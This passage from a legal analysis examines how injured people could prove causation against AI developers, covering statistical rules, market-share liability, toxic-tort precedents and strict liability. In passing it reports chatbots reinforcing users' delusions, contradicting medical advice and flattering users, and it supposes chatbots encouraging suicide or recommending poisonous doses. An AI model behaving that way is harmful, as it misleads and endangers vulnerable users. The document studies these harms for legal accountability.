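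Schachtman Law replies that the burden of proof lies on the claimant. That is right, and a claimant who can show only that the probability lies somewhere between 29 and 100 per cent has not shown that it exceeds 50. But the claimant can add other evidence, and Kozinski allowed for this in another footnote. Suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of a birth defect by 1.5 across the whole population. A smoker who never drinks might be able to show that smoking more than doubles the risk among non-drinkers. Other federal appeals courts have been less strict about requiring a doubled risk. Schachtman Law lists a 1999 decision over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that rejected a trial judge's demand for a radiation dose high enough to double the risk. In 2002 Kozinski's own court reversed a similar ruling about radiation from the Hanford nuclear site.

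Chatbot users often have a kind of individual evidence that toxic-tort claimants lack, because a court can read a chat log but nobody can watch a chemical damage a cell inside a patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A court could learn from his log what the chatbot told him, but not how ill the drugs would have made him without the chatbot.

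### Paying in proportion to the probability

Proportional liability gives each patient their damages multiplied by the probability of causation, instead of full damages when that probability is above 50 per cent and nothing when it is below. If every illness in the earlier example costs its victim $100,000 and everyone sues, the totals are as follows.

| Cases expected without the chatbot | Cases observed | Cases caused | Harm caused | Company pays under the doubling rule | Company pays under proportional liability |
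|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 | $120 million | $220 million | $120 million |

Under the proportional rule, the company pays for exactly the harm it caused, which Shavell's model requires for the right level of care. Under the doubling rule, it pays nothing if it causes up to 1,000 injuries, but must pay for more than 2,000 if it causes 1,001.

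The idea is old. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a 1982 proposal to make recovery proportional to the probability of causation and reports that courts had not adopted such reforms. They have still not done so for toxic torts in general. Many American states do apply similar reasoning when a doctor's late diagnosis has cost a patient a chance of recovery. (Market-share liability, which divides the bill among several makers, deals with a different kind of doubt.)

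One objection is that proportional liability makes the defendant pay the right total but gives each claimant the wrong amount. In the example with 1,400 cases, the 400 people whom the chatbot injured receive only 29 per cent of their losses, and most of the money goes to people it did not injure. This matters little for deterrence but a great deal for compensation. Some claims would also be too small to justify a lawsuit, since a 5 per cent share of a $100,000 loss is only $5,000, so the rule would work only if courts handled thousands of claims together.

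I find a more practical objection the hardest to answer.

 

Weak statistical links are common, and many come from flaws in the studies. If people who are already depressed use chatbots more, a survey might show a relative risk of 1.1 for a chatbot that harms nobody. Under the proportional rule, its maker would owe 9 per cent of the cost of every case of depression among its users. The doubling rule is crude, but it excludes many errors of this size. Proportional liability therefore depends on much better studies than most claimants can afford.

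### Agent Orange and the C8 Science Panel

Two American cases show what happens with and without such a study. From 1962 to 1971, the United States military sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, over Vietnam. Veterans who later developed cancers, or whose children had birth defects, began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s. They had little epidemiological evidence to support their claims, and few could show how much herbicide they had been exposed to.

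Seven chemical companies settled veterans' claims over Agent Orange for $180 million in May 1984, just before trial. Judge Jack Weinstein approved the settlement even though he thought the evidence of causation was weak. In 1985 he dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out of the settlement, because they could not prove that Agent Orange had caused their particular illnesses. The settlement fund paid totally disabled veterans, and the families of veterans who had died, without requiring them to prove causation. About 52,000 people received an average of roughly $3,800 before payments ended in 1994.

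The settlement ended the case for the companies and gave some families modest help, but it did not establish who was right. Better evidence came from outside the lawsuit, in regular scientific reviews that Congress ordered in 1991. By 1994, ten years after the settlement, the Institute of Medicine had found sufficient evidence linking the herbicides to several diseases, including non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

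The C8 case took the opposite course. DuPont used C8, also called PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and the chemical got into the drinking water of nearby towns. Residents sued in 2001. In a 2004 settlement, the two sides agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, acceptable to both, decide which diseases had a "probable link" to C8. DuPont paid for the work. DuPont could no longer dispute general causation for any disease the panel linked to C8, and the residents gave up their claims over any disease for which it found no link.

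The settlement also provided $70 million, which funded a survey in 2005 and 2006. About 69,000 people answered questions about their health, and most gave blood. Payments of up to $400 each helped persuade a large share of the community to take part. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions and the local water supply, and followed many residents over time. In 2011 and 2012 it reported probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many other conditions, including stroke and type 2 diabetes.

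About 3,500 people with the linked diseases then sued. They still had to prove specific causation, and DuPont argued in the first trial that obesity had caused the claimant's kidney cancer. The jury awarded her $1.6 million in 2015. After losing two more trials, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled the remaining cases in 2017 for $671 million. That was nearly four times the Agent Orange settlement, and it went to a far smaller group.

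The agreement helped claimants partly because it did not require exposure to have doubled their risk. In the panel's cancer research, the most exposed quarter of people had about 1.6 times the kidney cancer rate of the least exposed quarter, which the formula converts to a probability of causation below 40 per cent. A "probable link" meant only that a connection was more likely than not to exist, so kidney cancer patients could go to trial and use their own medical histories to argue that exposure had caused their cancer.

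The C8 procedure is probably the best model in American litigation for deciding what caused a disputed illness. But it needed a defendant rich enough to pay and willing to be bound by the panel's findings, an identifiable population, and a chemical that stays in the blood for years. It also took eight years from the settlement to the panel's last findings, and sixteen from the first lawsuit to the final settlement.

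### What a study of chatbots would have to measure

A chatbot study would first have to define exposure. PFOA is a single substance that researchers can measure in blood, but "using AI" covers everything from translation to romance. A study that measured only the amount of use could miss differences between these purposes. In a survey of Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* reports no association between how often students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. However, students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly more.

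Researchers also need a comparison group, and people who have never used a chatbot are becoming scarce. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and found that 89 per cent had used generative AI. The other 11 per cent may differ from their peers in many other ways. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead, but if light use also does some harm, that comparison will understate the effect.

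Illness itself can lead people to use AI, which is a more serious problem. A lonely or depressed person may well turn to a chatbot, whereas people do not drink more contaminated water because they are about to develop kidney cancer. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that American adults with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

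Finally, a chatbot can change while it is being studied. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too quick to flatter and agree with users. A study that spanned the update would average the effects of two rather different products, and one that took as long as the C8 panel would cover many generations of models. Its relative risk might be accurate for a chatbot that was no longer available, which would help past victims but would be little evidence about the current version.

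Rare illnesses also require very large studies. Suppose an illness strikes 3 people in 10,000 each year and chatbots double the risk. In a study of 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users, there would be on average six cases among users and three among non-users after a year, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 people in each group, the averages would be 60 and 30, which would be convincing.

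### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 found

None of the best studies so far yields a relative risk that a claimant could use to prove causation. The largest hospital study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had worsened their symptoms. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, and 24 of the interactions appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

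Bergson and colleagues did not compare rates of psychosis in users and non-users. They also relied on clinicians to ask about chatbots and record the answers, so they may have missed many cases. In 18 of the 28 cases, they judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in only three that it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. If that pattern holds, many claims will involve illness that a chatbot worsened or brought on earlier, and the doubling formula is least reliable for those claims.

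*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports that users, relatives and friends sent to a support group. Delusions appeared in 102 of the reports and suicides in four. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025, soon after the GPT-4o update, but chatbot use was also growing fast. Every case involved both chatbot use and reported harm, so there is no comparison group. Morrin and colleagues present the work as an early warning signal, not as evidence of causation.

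Surveys do allow a comparison between AI users and other people. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, questioned 20,847 adults in spring 2025. Among daily AI users, 32.0 per cent had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9 per cent of everyone else. The relative risk is therefore 1.24, which gives a probability of causation of 19 per cent. If AI use caused the whole gap, it would account for 61 cases of depression in every 1,000 daily users, and none of those people could win on these figures alone. But Perlis and colleagues questioned people only once, and they stress that depression may equally have led to heavier use.

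The survey of young adults by Buck and Maheux comes closer to a doubling of risk. People who used generative AI several times a day had 2.56 times the odds of a high score on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. High scores occurred in 53 of 113 heavy users (47 per cent) and 188 of 732 lighter users (26 per cent), so the relative risk is about 1.8. A lawyer who presented the odds ratio as a relative risk would overstate the association, because odds ratios exaggerate relative risks when the outcome is common. A high score is also not a diagnosis, and people who had never used generative AI scored about the same on average as those who had.

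Randomised trials can rule out the possibility that illness led people to use a chatbot, because the researchers decide who gets one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) appears to summarise the same trial, and reports 183 participants in total and no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) ran a month-long trial comparing chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with ones that avoided it. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of a twentieth of a standard deviation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot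 Use* (2025) links heavier daily use to greater emotional dependence over four weeks, but its trial had no group without a chatbot, and participants largely chose how long to chat.

Defendants will cite these trials, which are evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a chatbot harms the average person. The trials provide almost no evidence about psychosis, which is too rare to show up among 183 people, or about the effects of confiding in a chatbot for six years. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, so the gap is not due to a lack of interest. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

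AI companies hold much of what a better study would need. Their logs can show who used which model, when and for how long, which is a more exact record of exposure than the C8 panel had. When a company releases an update to some users before others, researchers could compare the two groups' later health records, with the users' consent. This would avoid much of the problem that people may use a model more because they are already ill. A settlement of the coordinated cases against OpenAI could pay for this work and bind both sides to the result, as DuPont's did. A study that began in 2027 would report in 2035 if it took as long as the C8 panel.

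## What if nobody can tell whose AI system did the harm?

Unlike the residents in the C8 case, who always knew which company had polluted their water, the hospital in the earlier hypothetical cannot tell which of four developers published the open-weight model that its attackers used. If all four are equally likely, the hospital can show only a 25 per cent probability that any particular developer published it. Under the ordinary rule, it recovers none of its $40 million, even if all four developers were careless.

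Courts have faced this problem in cases involving shotguns, drugs, paint and asbestos. In some, judges let claimants win without identifying the wrongdoer, but only under conditions that many AI harms would not meet.

### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. Both men fired at the same bird, in Summers's direction, from 75 yards away. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each man was 50 per cent likely to have fired it, which falls just short of "more likely than not".

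In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired negligently, and nobody could tell which of them had fired the pellet that caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter had to pay for the whole injury unless he could show that the pellet was not his. Otherwise, both could have escaped liability because of the doubt. This rule, called alternative liability, generally requires that everyone who might have caused the injury was at fault and is before the court. Section 830 of the German Civil Code contains a similar rule.

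The hospital might meet these conditions. If all four developers had negligently published their models, a court could hold each liable for the full $40 million. But the argument would fail if one of them had taken reasonable care, or if the attackers might have used a fifth model from a developer the court could not reach. Judges also become less comfortable with the rule as the number of suspects grows.

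A federal court in New York extended the idea in 1972, in a case about 13 children injured by blasting caps. The six defendants, who made up almost the whole American industry, had all left warnings off individual caps and handed some safety work to their trade association. The court was prepared to shift the burden of proof to all six if the children proved that one of them had made the caps. AI developers that set safety standards through a common industry body could face the same argument, but the court warned against applying it to an industry of countless small producers.

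### The DES cases

DES was a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer, at least ten years after their exposure in the womb. By then records had disappeared, and few mothers knew which company had made their pills. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not bring them all to court, and it was possible that none of the five companies in her appeal had made the pills her mother took.

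In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let Sindell's case continue under what became known as market-share liability. She had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay a part of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

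The majority reasoned that, over many cases, a company with 10 per cent of sales would pay for about 10 per cent of the injuries, roughly the share its pills had caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a claimant it had very probably not injured. That is correct, and the majority accepted it so that each company's total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused.

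Working out the market shares took years of litigation, and California eventually settled on national figures. New York's highest court learned from this in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), when nearly 500 similar cases were pending in the state, and used the national market from the start. It also refused to let a company escape liability by proving that its pills had not reached the claimant's mother, because such proof often depended on luck, like having made a pill with an unusual shape. The judges conceded that this broke the link between liability and causation in a single case, since a company would pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

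Courts in Missouri and Iowa rejected all such theories. Washington adopted a variant in which the companies start with equal shares and each can reduce its share by proving how much it actually sold.

### Three developers and $10 million of harm

Suppose that developers A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market for a type of AI system. The systems injure people who cannot tell which developer's product was involved, and the victims' losses total $10 million. No developer is more likely than not to have caused any particular injury, so the victims receive nothing under the ordinary rule. Under market-share liability, A pays $5 million, B pays $3 million and C pays $2 million.

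Suppose that A has gone bankrupt. In California and New York, a company never pays more than its own share, so B and C still owe $5 million between them and the victims lose the other half. California might not allow the suit, because B and C together sold only half of the product. The judges in *Sindell* mentioned a proposal to require that the companies being sued had sold 75 to 80 per cent of the product, but did not set a figure.

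| Rule | Victims receive if all three are in court | If C is missing | If A is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| California and New York | $10 million | $8 million | $5 million, if the court allows the suit |
| Washington, if nobody can prove any share | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

In Washington, the companies still in court pay the missing company's share unless they can prove how large that share or their own was. The choice of rule therefore decides whether victims or surviving companies bear the loss when a developer disappears, which matters in a young industry where some of today's developers may not exist in ten years.

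### Why the products had to be interchangeable

Market share is a good measure of harm only if every maker's product is equally dangerous. Let n be the number of times people use one developer's system, N the number for all developers together, and r the harm per use. If r is the same for everyone, the total harm is rN, and the developer's bill is:

(n / N) × rN = rn

If the three systems are equally dangerous per use, each company's bill equals the harm its own system caused. This no longer holds if the risks differ. Suppose C's system is six times as dangerous per use as the other two. C then causes $6 million of the $10 million in harm, while A causes $2.5 million and B $1.5 million. But the bills are still $5 million for A, $3 million for B and $2 million for C.

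The effect on safety is worse. If C made its system as safe as the others, total harm would fall by $5 million, to $5 million, but C's bill would fall by only $1 million, to $1 million. C would therefore not buy a safeguard that cost $2 million, even if it prevented all $5 million of that harm. This problem hardly arose with DES, because the formula was fixed and no maker could produce a safer version.

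Most courts have therefore limited market-share liability to interchangeable, or "fungible", products. New York's judges called DES "a singular case". Wisconsin went further in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005, text on FindLaw). Thomas had suffered lead poisoning as a child, allegedly from paint in houses built in 1900 and 1905. He could not say who had made the white lead pigment in the paint, and manufacturers had used three different chemical formulas. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the formulas did not have to match. Products can be interchangeable because they do the same job, are indistinguishable or carry the same risk. White lead met all three descriptions, since the poison in every version was lead.

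Wisconsin's version, called risk contribution, also lets jurors consider factors other than sales, such as whether a company tested its product, warned the public or kept selling after it should have known of the danger. In the example above, they could make C pay more than 20 per cent. New York's judges considered this approach in *Hymowitz* and found it the most refined, but they feared that juries in hundreds of cases would reach inconsistent results.

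The experiment did not last. About 170 lawsuits followed *Thomas*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint Verdict* (2021). Three claimants won $6 million at trial in 2019. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2021, partly because the trial judge had applied the risk-contribution theory to companies that made paint with other firms' pigment.

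In 2011, Wisconsin's legislature had already restricted the theory for later cases. The statute, as published by FindLaw, now allows it only for chemically and physically identical products without a distinguishing label. The claimant must have no other remedy and must sue manufacturers that account for at least 80 per cent of sales in the state. An AI model is very unlikely to qualify because it has no chemical composition.

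### The English asbestos cases

English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer. In the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust in more than one job and could not show which employer's dust had caused the disease. In theory, a single fibre might have been enough. The judges relaxed the but-for test so that an employer was liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the risk, and a claimant could recover full damages from any such employer, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fairchild reasoning published* reported at the time.

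Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, which left victims to bear the loss whenever a former employer was insolvent. Within months, Parliament reversed the change for mesothelioma through the Compensation Act 2006. The UK Supreme Court has since confirmed that any employer responsible for a significant exposure is again liable for the whole loss. That employer can seek contributions from the others. For lung cancer, the courts have kept proportional shares. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the trial judge made each of six employers pay in proportion to the risk it had added, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

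Every employer in *Fairchild* had exposed the worker to its dust, whereas a particular claimant's mother had never taken most DES makers' pills. The hospital is therefore closer to *Sindell*, and the student who confided in several companies' chatbots is closer to *Fairchild*. But the House of Lords refused to extend *Fairchild*'s liability for added risk to medical negligence in general, and no English court has yet applied it to depression.

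### Are AI models interchangeable?

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some injuries may appear only years after use, as they did with DES. She gives AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition as possible examples. She also thinks the doctrine could encourage companies to document and track what they release.

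A company's incentive to keep good logs would depend on which state's rule applied. Under California's rule, a company could use its logs to prove that its model was not involved, and it would then pay nothing. The company would still be liable under New York's rule even with that proof, so it would have less reason to keep the logs.

The claim that models are similar is the weakest part of Lior's argument. Two chatbots may do the same job and write indistinguishable text, which satisfies two of the three meanings in *Thomas*. But the arithmetic depends on the third, equal risk, and one chatbot may write malicious code when the other refuses. Even one company's models can differ in this way between versions.

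It is also unclear what the "market" would be. Suppose that B has 30 per cent of users, but its business customers run its model day and night and account for 65 per cent of all tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. B would owe $3 million if a court counted users and $6.5 million if it counted tokens. If the court counted downloads and C were the only developer to publish its weights, C would owe the full $10 million. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because one person can copy a downloaded model a thousand times while another never runs it.

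In *Sindell*, the court counted only the DES that companies had sold to prevent miscarriage. The equivalent for the hospital would be each model's share of use in cyberattacks, and nobody has figures for that.

Liability is also harder to assign when a model has been modified. One developer may publish the weights, a hobbyist may retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and a website may then distribute the result. All three contributed to what the attackers used. In a rough parallel with the lead litigation, the original developer is like the pigment maker and the hobbyist is like the paint company. But the hobbyist made the model more dangerous, which the paint companies did not do to the pigment. Wisconsin's approach works better here than a pure sales formula, because jurors could ask who tested the model and who removed its safeguards. They would still have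 to know which modified version the attackers had used.

### The advantage of being hard to trace

A developer can offer a model through its own servers, where it can log each request, or it can publish the weights and be unable to see how people use them. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring victims to prove causation gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. After a cyberattack with a published model, victims will often be unable to show which model the attackers used.

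Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $100 million of harm if it offers only hosted access, and expects victims to be able to trace 80 per cent of that harm to it. If it published the weights instead, it would expect $200 million of harm, of which victims could trace only 10 per cent. A developer that pays for all traceable harm would then expect to pay $80 million if it hosted the model and $20 million if it published the weights. Publishing would save it $60 million while doubling the harm.

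Strict liability would not solve this, because claimants would still have to prove whose model it was. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets the problem, since a jury may find it careless to choose the riskier form of release without a good reason, but a developer that nobody can identify won't face a jury. Market-share liability would reduce the advantage more directly, because even an untraceable developer would pay something. However, careful developers would then pay for attacks that used other companies' models.

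Courts could also shift the burden of proof to a developer whose own choices made the evidence unavailable. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) offers some precedent. A father and son drowned in a California hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have been a witness, so the court required the hotel to disprove causation. The judges in *Sindell* declined to treat the DES makers the same way because the evidence had disappeared mainly through the passage of time. A developer that deliberately gives up the ability to log dangerous uses by publishing its model's weights looks more like the hotel. Its best argument would be that publishing weights has real benefits, such as letting outside researchers examine the model.

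Identifying the model might not be enough either. Its developer could argue that if it had published nothing, the attackers would have used one of the other three models and the hospital would still have lost $40 million. The hospital would probably need the court to be lenient about causation, as Ramakrishnan notes judges often are when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

### Developers, deployers and users

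Other AI injuries involve a chain of companies and people. For example, a developer trains a model, a clinic's software supplier builds an app on it, and a nurse follows the app's advice and gives a patient the wrong dose. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, sees the spread of causation across many parties as the main challenge for tort law, and thinks talk of "autonomous" AI distracts from it.

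Courts can deal more easily with a chain of failures that each contributed to an injury than with a group of parties of whom only one caused it. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might have escaped injury if the developer had tested the model better, the supplier had checked its output or the nurse had questioned the dose. Each failure can pass the but-for test, so a court can hold several parties liable for the same injury.

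The victim can also usually identify the last company in the supply chain. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, and the customer never had to find out whose model was behind the chatbot. Lior would generally place liability on whoever had most control over the system. She expects that to be the developer at first and, as use spreads, more often the business that operates the system. If several parties shared control, she would make each liable for the whole loss. This would protect victims of a small app company that could not pay, but it would also make developers liable for harm caused by customers they can supervise only loosely.

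### What technical records can prove

Logs are the most useful evidence of which AI system produced an output. A good log records the account that sent a request, the time, the model version and the answer. It does not show whether anyone acted on the answer, and a victim who doesn't know which company to sue may not know whose logs to request.

Provenance marks can be digitally signed labels attached to a file or watermarks, which are faint patterns in an image, a recording or the choice of words. A mark can link a fake video to a company's system, though not necessarily to the person who requested it. But a screenshot can remove a label, rewriting can destroy a text watermark, and someone who runs an open-weight model can often turn the marking off. The absence of a company's mark is therefore weak evidence that its model was not involved.

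Agent identifiers would work like number plates for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as buying goods or moving money. Before acting on a website, an agent could present a credential naming the business or person responsible for it. This would help after an accident, when the operator has no reason to hide. Criminals would use stolen credentials or look for sites that did not check them, so the hospital would probably gain little.

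When many AI agents interact, a claimant may have complete records and still have no one to hold liable. Suppose 1,000 savers each have an AI agent that manages their money. The same rumour reaches all the agents, they withdraw the savings within a minute, and the bank fails. The bank's creditors can use identifiers and logs to trace every withdrawal to an agent, but no single withdrawal passes the but-for test, because the bank would still have failed if only the other 999 agents had withdrawn. Each agent may also have acted sensibly for its owner. Courts face a similar difficulty when thousands of companies contribute to climate change. The answer could be different if all 1,000 agents ran on the same model. A single change by its developer might then have prevented the run, so the creditors would have at least one company whose conduct made a difference.

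## Can an injured person prove what went wrong inside an AI system?

Even when everyone knows which AI system caused an injury, the injured person has to prove that its developer did something wrong. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take, follows its answer and damages his liver. He has the transcript and knows which company to sue, but he must prove that the company was careless if he sues in negligence, or that the chatbot was defective if he sues under product liability. An AI model consists of billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and even its developer usually can't tell why they produced a wrong answer.

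Lawyers call this the "black box" problem. In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that lawsuits over self-driving cars would turn into costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks such worries are probably overblown, because courts decide whether drivers were careless without understanding their brains. In a case about a car's design, a court looks at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car and the car's accident record. The man with the damaged liver could likewise ask whether the developer had tested the system's answers about medicines, how often those answers were wrong and what the developer did when it found out.

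Abraham is now more optimistic. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can overcome most black-box obstacles with existing standards, such as reasonable conduct and defective design, which do not depend on how a system reached its decision.

Claimants still need experts to explain a developer's records to a jury, and experts without ties to AI companies may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent groups that test AI models. Some of these founders may still own shares in the companies, and the groups depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models.

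### Would the test have prevented the injury?

Suppose the developer skipped a safety test that its competitors all run. The man must prove that skipping the test was careless, that the chatbot's answer injured him, and that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the fault and delayed the release. Scholars call this last requirement "tortious-aspect causation", because the careless aspect of the developer's conduct must have caused the harm.

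If the test had a 70 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and the developer would have fixed an exposed fault 60 per cent of the time, the chance that testing would have saved his liver is 42 per cent, so he loses under the ordinary rule. If the developer always fixed the faults it found, the chance would be 70 per cent and he would win. Oddly, this could help a company with a record of ignoring its own tests, because it could argue that one more test would have changed nothing.

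Slow harms make the requirement even harder to meet. The student who became depressed after confiding in a chatbot for six years might show that a careful developer would have run a month-long trial before release. But trials of about that length have found little or no effect on the average user's emotional health. A trial of her chatbot might well have found nothing, and the company would then have released the same product. In that case, the company's carelessness made no difference to her, so a court that rejected her claim for lack of proof would not be making a mistake that more lenient rules could correct.

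### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, would avoid the question by making developers strictly liable. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone who loses a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger can recover damages even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. Under the same rule, the man with the damaged liver would have to show only that the chatbot's answer injured him, and could ignore the skipped test.

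Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. He also thinks it would push developers to look for new safety methods, while negligence law requires them only to adopt established ones. In a 2026 manuscript, he argues that negligence law provides no basis for liability when an AI system behaves dangerously in a way that no known precaution could have prevented.

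Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court likewise held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. This is unsurprising, since a jury might award punitive damages against a developer that argued this.

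One of Ramakrishnan's two further objections to strict liability is that it could discourage useful answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used information about doses to harm themselves might make its chatbot refuse to discuss doses, although most people who ask have good reasons. Weil would reward the benefits of AI separately, through grants and tax credits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to encourage particular answers in particular circumstances.

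The other objection concerns bankruptcy. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
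| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, which can't lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful company can escape liability altogether.

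His figures only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because paying $50 million and no damages is better than paying an expected $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Strict liability is limited for slow and diffuse harms because the student and the hospital would still have to prove causation. Weil accepts that no form of tort liability can handle political disinformation, which he calls a "legally noncompensable" harm.

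### How courts already relax the proof

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that courts already help claimants show that carelessness caused their injury. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, the claimant can rarely prove that a warning would have prevented the injury. Many American courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption", which lets a jury assume that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning. A court could similarly assume that a developer would have acted on a failed safety test.

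*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) went further. Staff at a naval hospital had negligently told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The drug might have made her ill even at the normal dose, in which case the hospital's mistake would not have caused her illness. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

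In another federal case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard. By the time the crew noticed he was missing, nobody had seen him for more than five hours, so a search might well have failed. The appeals court still made the shipowner pay full damages.

This leniency is fairly easy to apply because American juries usually decide only whether the defendant is liable, instead of ruling on carelessness and causation separately. A judge who sees strong evidence of carelessness can let the case go to the jury even if the evidence of causation is weak.

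Ramakrishnan suggests that strict liability might even make causation harder to prove, if judges no longer heard the evidence of carelessness that now makes them lenient about such proof. He admits this is speculative.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Courts can also make carelessness itself easier to prove. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was negligent. If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't have to find out who let go of it. Many states have a similar rule for products, which lets a claimant use an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

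Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine for AI within negligence law. He offers two possible definitions. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, such as stealing money. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager to kill himself, or tells a paranoid man that his mother is plotting against him, would qualify. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous dose of a painkiller probably would too.

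A claimant who proved such a malfunction could go to the jury without other evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help people who can't find or afford an expert. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The claimant would still have to prove causation.

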